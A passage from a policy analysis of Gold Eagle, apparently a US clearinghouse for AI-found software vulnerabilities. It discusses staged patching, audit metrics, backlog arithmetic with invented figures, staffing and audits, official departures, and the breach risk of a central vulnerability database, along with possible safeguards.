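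The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, traced the flight stoppage to two types of network router that didn't work together. Moving a telephone circuit from copper to fiber made the problem worse and flooded the network with messages. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a "bad installation and a bad configuration" had exposed a design flaw (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). The work was an equipment upgrade, and neither L3Harris nor Bedford mentioned a security patch in explaining the failure.

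JPMorgan blamed a software bug in one of its own hardware systems, according to Slashdot's *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks* (2026). A faulty patch could have introduced the bug, which would fit what bank executives reportedly told Congress. The NSA hasn't published a technical explanation. Hurried patching probably contributed to some of the bank problems and perhaps to the NSA's, but it's a poor explanation for all of the week's problems.

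### Releasing patches in stages

Former security officials warned after the outages that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause downtime if staff aren't careful (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). The usual precaution is a staged release, in which an operator patches a few machines, watches them, and then patches more.

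Suppose a hospital has 1,000 computers and a patch will crash 5% of them, or 50. The hospital patches 10 computers on Monday, with a 60% chance that none will crash. If none do, it patches another 100 on Tuesday, and the chance that all of those will work is less than 1%. The hospital would almost certainly find the problem and stop there, with five or six broken computers instead of 50. The first groups should include different kinds of computer, since patching 110 identical office machines would reveal little about the ones in the operating rooms.

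Staging can't catch every problem. Microsoft's defect appeared only when several conditions coincided, months after the July update. The FAA had installed 68 similar devices without trouble before the one that flooded its network. Operators also need a quick way to undo a change, and enough spare capacity to keep one failure from spreading.

The same approach could work across organizations. Gold Eagle could ask five utilities with different pumps to install the P2 update first, then send their results to the other 295. Treasury could encourage interdependent banks to change their payment systems on different days. During the JPMorgan outage, U.S. Bank said its systems weren't directly affected, but its customers could still face delays when sending money elsewhere.

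The drawback of patching in stages is that the last group stays vulnerable longest, when attackers can already use the patch to find the flaw. For the P2, all 300 utilities should block the port immediately, then install the update in stages. If attackers are already using a flaw and no temporary measure works, operators may have to patch everything at once and accept that some systems will break. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told reporters that faster patching might cause more outages but was still "vital."

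After the November failures, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates banks, asked lenders about the effects, according to The Straits Times. It could also question a bank that left a dangerous flaw open for weeks.

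## Judging whether Gold Eagle works

Suppose Gold Eagle sends a patch to 300 water utilities, 200 install it, and it stops the pumps at 20 of those. Officials who count patches sent can report 300 successes, but only 180 utilities have both the fix and working pumps. An auditor needs to track each flaw until it no longer threatens anyone, because totals of reports received or notices issued are a poor measure of safety.

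### Measuring results

An auditor could calculate most of the measures below from Gold Eagle's case records. The share of operators protected would also require a survey.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports confirmed | Reports confirmed as real, divided by reports checked | Depends on who sends the reports |
| Time from report to confirmation | Median days between the two dates | Leaves out reports still waiting |
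| Time from confirmation to patch | Median days between the two dates | The vendor controls most of it, and a quick patch may be incomplete |
| Share of affected operators protected | Operators that installed the fix or blocked the attack, divided by all operators with the flaw | Often nobody knows how many operators have the flaw |
| Duplicates removed | Reports merged, divided by reports received | Rises when teams scan the same software, and includes wrong merges |
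| False reports passed on | Reports that prove false after reaching a maintainer, divided by all reports sent | Staff can lower it by sending very little |
| Leaks | Flaws that outsiders learned of from Gold Eagle before publication | Many leaks go unnoticed |

The confirmation rate can change a lot without any change in the analysts' work. Suppose 94% of one AI developer's reports are real but only 30% of the general public's are. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented.) If the developer sends 900 of one month's 1,000 reports and the public sends the rest, Gold Eagle will confirm about 88%. If those shares are reversed the next month, the rate will fall to about 36%. Officials should therefore publish separate rates for different kinds of submitter.

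Duplicate reports need to be counted both when they arrive at the clearinghouse and when they reach maintainers. The first count should fall if teams divide up the scanning, and the second should stay close to zero. If officials published only the number of duplicates removed, a high number caused by poorly coordinated scanning could be mistaken for good work by the software.

The share of operators protected is the measure closest to the program's purpose, but it can be high even when the operators at greatest risk are unprotected. If 240 of the 300 utilities with the invented Tarnbrook P2 controller have blocked the attack, 80% are protected, but the other 60 could be the ones whose controllers attackers can reach from the internet.

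Leaks are the hardest to count because when a flaw becomes public early, someone may have leaked it or another researcher may have found it independently. AI has made independent discovery more likely. A copied test file or a phrase from the original report would point to a leak. An auditor should treat a count of zero leaks with caution unless Gold Eagle can show how it looks for them.

### Why the program needs a baseline

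Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the program should establish a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped." In her post for Luta Security, she recommended comparing the share of flaws fixed, the time to a patch, and how often the same bugs return before and after a new program starts. Tracking repeat bugs would reveal hurried patches that fix only part of the problem.

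Gold Eagle is already running, so its staff would have to reconstruct the figures from before it began. VINCE has held disclosure cases since 2020, and its records could show how long earlier cases took. There is probably no similar record of how many operators installed each patch, so the first survey would have to be the baseline for that measure.

A comparison over time can still mislead, because the number of AI findings rose sharply in 2026. Suppose the median time vendors took to patch a confirmed flaw rose from 60 days in the year before Gold Eagle to 75 days in the year after. The program would seem to have slowed them down, but if they took 110 days in that second year to patch similar flaws that never went through Gold Eagle, it probably helped.

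This comparison works only if the flaws in the two groups are alike. Coordinators tend to take the harder cases, which are slow with or without help. An auditor should compare cases with the same severity, a similar number of vendors and the same history of replies.

A backlog would allow a fairer test. When several equally urgent cases are waiting, staff could choose at random which to take first. The auditor could then compare how quickly people fixed the cases taken first with those taken later, over the same period, without making any case wait behind a less urgent one.

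### What the government has published

The government appears to have published no performance figures for Gold Eagle between the July launch and early December 2026. The White House gave no totals at the launch, and accounts of CISA's August fact sheet contain no results.

None of the seven measures in the table has a public value. Officials also haven't said how many cases are waiting, how old the oldest one is, or how many people work on them. Without these figures, outsiders can't estimate even roughly how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled.

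The need to keep unpatched flaws secret justifies withholding product names but not totals. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful if officials reported, for example, that Gold Eagle confirmed 800 flaws last quarter and vendors patched 300 of them. Officials could combine small categories if a number might reveal a particular product.

Anthropic already publishes totals of this kind for its own scans. Soon after Gold Eagle's launch, Moussouris complained that the company's count of fixed bugs had not changed since May 22. Anthropic has since updated its figures, and outsiders can check whether its backlog is shrinking, which they can't do for Gold Eagle.

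Cybersecurity Dive reports that Treasury will need to share success stories to build trust. These stories could help with recruitment, and outsiders could learn a lot about how the program works from a detailed account of one case. But officials would choose which stories to tell, so an auditor would also need to see the cases that went badly.

The House Financial Services Committee could reasonably ask Treasury for the figures on Gold Eagle. At a hearing on December 1, Representative Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, said that from January it would no longer "turn a blind eye to cyber threats." *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that she was criticizing financial regulators' security, including a recent break-in at a Treasury bureau.

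### How a backlog grows

Suppose 50 valid cases arrive each day and analysts can finish 30. The backlog grows by 20 a day, so after 30 days it holds 600 cases. If analysts handle them in order, a case that arrives then will wait 20 days:

600 / 30 = 20

A monthly report could make this delay look much shorter than it is. By day 30, analysts have finished 900 cases. The earliest cases hardly waited and the latest waited 12 days, so the average is about six days. Officials could truthfully publish that average even though new submitters face a 20-day wait. They should therefore also publish the number and age of unfinished cases.

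If five of each day's 50 cases are urgent and analysts always handle those first, they have time left for 25 of the 45 ordinary cases.

| After 30 days | In order of arrival | Urgent cases first |
|---|---|---|
| Cases waiting | 600 | 600 |
| Wait for a new urgent case | 20 days | Less than a day |
| Wait for a new ordinary case | 20 days | 24 days |

Ranking gets the urgent cases through with a modest delay to the others, but it doesn't shrink the backlog. It also depends on analysts recognizing an urgent case before fully examining it. If they misjudge one urgent case in ten, a dangerous flaw joins the slow queue every two days. If more than 30 urgent cases arrive each day, analysts will never reach the ordinary ones.

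More staff or better tools could clear the backlog. If new software let the same analysts finish 60 cases a day, they would clear the 600 waiting cases in 60 days. But maintainers would then receive 60 confirmed flaws a day instead of 30. If they could fix only 20, the number waiting for patches would grow by 40 a day instead of 10. Gold Eagle would look faster by its own measures, but people would be no safer unless the faster checking helped maintainers fix the right flaws first.

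This is why Moussouris thinks finding bugs was never the main limit. She points out that people still do most of the validating and fixing, and she advises new programs to practice on known bugs before they take on new ones. In her view, one organization can handle far fewer flaws than exist in all critical infrastructure software and important open-source packages. Gold Eagle could therefore start with a limited set of products, publish how many cases it can handle, and expand only when its queue stays short.

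### Analysts and funding

CERT/CC and CISA have the most experience with this work, but neither obviously has staff to spare. CISA's move to VINCE-NT may have eased the analyst shortage Moussouris described at CERT/CC, but it probably added to CISA's own work.

Cybersecurity Dive says President Trump had "hollowed out" CISA before the clearinghouse began, but agency-wide cuts don't show how many people handle vulnerability cases. A legislator should ask how many analysts are assigned to Gold Eagle, how many cases each one finishes, and how much of their time still goes to ordinary disclosures. The program also needs its own budget to plan hiring, but Treasury didn't specifically request one in its 2027 budget.

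Treasury's record is better documented. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's internal watchdog, regularly reviews how Treasury shares information under the 2015 Sharing Act. The OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) covers 2023 and 2024 and concludes that the department's work was adequate and followed the Act.

Two Treasury offices shared the information. The department's security operations center issued four early warnings. The Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection, which works with financial companies, produced 118 items, including circulars and notices about signs of attack, and held monthly threat briefings. The auditors reviewed all 122 documents, found no personal information in them, and judged that Treasury had promptly passed on what it received.

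This is encouraging, but it came to only about five documents a month. In the example above, Gold Eagle would receive ten times that many valid cases every day. Sharing a warning about an attack is also simpler than reproducing a flaw, finding its maintainer and helping to arrange a patch. The audit's stated questions covered matters such as policies, privacy, classification and timeliness, but not whether banks that received a notice became safer.

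The auditors also reported two problems that could matter more for a larger program. Treasury had trouble receiving some threat information, although its managers said this had done no harm. The security operations center said that slow onboarding made it harder to replace departing staff who had security clearances. If Gold Eagle uses intelligence to rank flaws, it will also need staff with clearances.

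A later audit might examine Gold Eagle, because the 2015 Sharing Act covers information about vulnerabilities. But Treasury OIG published its review of 2023 and 2024 about 15 months after that period ended. With the same delay, a review of 2025 and 2026 would appear in spring 2028. Congress would have to ask for an earlier review to fix problems while the program was still new.

### The departures in October and November

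Two officials with important roles in this work have left or announced plans to leave. On October 23, DiMolfetta reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, CISA's vulnerability response chief, planned to start a new job in November after nearly six years at the agency. According to Infosecurity Magazine's profile *Lindsey Cerkovnik*, she led the teams responsible for coordinated disclosure, the catalog of known exploited flaws, and the ranking of vulnerabilities. Her branch also helped oversee the CVE Program.

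Gold Eagle depends on all of this work. Her departure also came at an awkward time, while CISA was moving to VINCE-NT. Her teams lost a leader who knew how the parts worked together, though they may have managed the change smoothly without her.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross presented Gold Eagle to reporters in July. On November 19, Geller (2026) reported that Cairncross was leaving the government and had lost favor after clashing with other officials over AI security. Geller thought his departure added uncertainty to the administration's cybersecurity policy.

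His departure probably matters less to the daily handling of cases than Cerkovnik's does, because Treasury and CISA run the program. It could matter more when agencies disagree, for example over who may see an unpatched flaw. Congress created his office to coordinate cyber policy across the government. Frazier (2026) had already asked in June whether it had the tools to do so for AI, in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*.

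The effect of either departure on Gold Eagle remains unclear. Monthly figures on the backlog and the time to confirmation would help show whether work slowed after November, and help a new official recognize a problem that began before they arrived.

### The risk of one large database

Moussouris warns that a central collection of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target." An attacker who broke into it could take flaws from more than a thousand projects and companies without attacking each one.

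Suppose 1,000 projects each hold five unpatched flaws and each has a 1% chance of a break-in during the year. On average, attackers would steal 50 flaws. Suppose Gold Eagle then keeps a copy of all 5,000 and also has a 1% chance of a break-in. The copy adds another 50 to the average loss, but a single break-in would expose all 5,000 flaws, far more than maintainers could patch at once. Gold Eagle could reduce the added average to five by cutting its risk to 0.1%, but such a valuable target would attract more skilled attackers.

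Validating and prioritizing vulnerabilities helps defenders, but it would also make Gold Eagle's data more useful to anyone who stole it. An attacker who stole raw AI findings would have to sort through false reports and duplicates, while Gold Eagle's records may hold confirmed flaws, tests that reproduce them and notes on which are most dangerous.

AI also weakens Moussouris's argument somewhat, because attackers with a capable model could find many of the same flaws themselves. They would gain most from stealing the ones that are hard to find. A stolen flaw loses much of its value once operators have the patch, so a theft becomes more damaging as the backlog grows.

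### Past security flaws in VINCE

VINCE itself has had security flaws. cvelogic's *cert vince CVE Vulnerabilities* lists six that became public between 2022 and 2024, along with the versions that fixed them. The most serious, with a severity score of 8.8, let someone with an account hide a saved program object in a user's profile. The server might run the attacker's code when anyone opened that profile, and the attacker might then have been able to read private cases.

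Two years later, in 2024, CERT/CC fixed a related flaw that let an administrator put the same kind of object in a profile. By then, restrictions on the server limited the likely damage to disrupting the service. Moussouris wants programs to measure this sort of recurrence. A second flaw from 2024 exposed information about users to other logged-in users, which could matter to a finder who wanted to stay anonymous.

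Attackers needed an account to exploit five of the six flaws directly, and had to trick a logged-in user into triggering the other. That offers limited reassurance, because researchers and vendors around the world use VINCE. The list doesn't show that anyone exploited these flaws, and six in three years isn't alarming for a complex website, but it does show that Gold Eagle should expect more flaws.

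Ordinary use of the platform also carries risks. CERT/CC explains that everyone in a VINCE case can read the whole discussion, including messages posted before they joined. This helps vendors work together, but if 40 vendors share a case, an attacker needs only one of their passwords to read it. VINCE-NT may handle access differently, but CISA has said little publicly about its security.

The agencies' security records give submitters some reason to worry. Moussouris notes that access keys for CISA's Amazon cloud systems sat in a public code repository for six months. In late November, Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some systems offline after an intruder got into part of its network, and Bracken also reports recent breaches at the CIA and the FBI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had already called for better protection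 of data in Treasury's payment systems in *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026). None of these cases involved Gold Eagle, and its systems may be better protected.

### Possible safeguards

Moussouris recommends strict access control, a plan for a breach, and a "zero trust" design, in which the system checks every request, even those from inside the network. For example, an analyst working on the Marlow Image Library case would have access to that case but not to the one about the P2 controller. Each case could have its own encryption key, and the system could raise an alarm if someone tried to download hundreds of cases.

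Deduplication makes this harder, because software has to compare each new report with all the others. Gold Eagle could do the comparison on an isolated computer that returns only the case numbers of possible matches. An analyst would then ask for access to those cases. This would slow the work a little, but an attacker who stole one analyst's password would get a few cases instead of thousands.

Staff could also keep less information, since they may no longer need the test file once the vendor has reproduced a flaw. They should store the list of affected operators separately from the technical details. A few decoy cases about products that don't exist would help detect leaks. If someone outside the program searched for one of these products, staff would know that information had leaked.

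A plan for a breach has to cover the first few hours. Staff would need a current list of maintainers, a way to reach them if VINCE-NT was offline, and temporary measures ready for the most dangerous flaws. They could practice once a year with invented cases. Promising to warn submitters within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, would also help, because they could then begin protecting their own systems.

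Officials told The Record and other outlets in July that they were building a leak-resistant way to share vulnerabilities, but they have said very little else about it. They appear to have published no rules since then on who can open a case, how long staff keep the details, or when submitters would learn of a break-in.

Telling the vendor first reduces the risk in the meantime, because the vendor can start work on the patch before the finding enters another database. A participant can also send Gold Eagle a test that only crashes the program, and withhold any working attack unless an analyst needs it.
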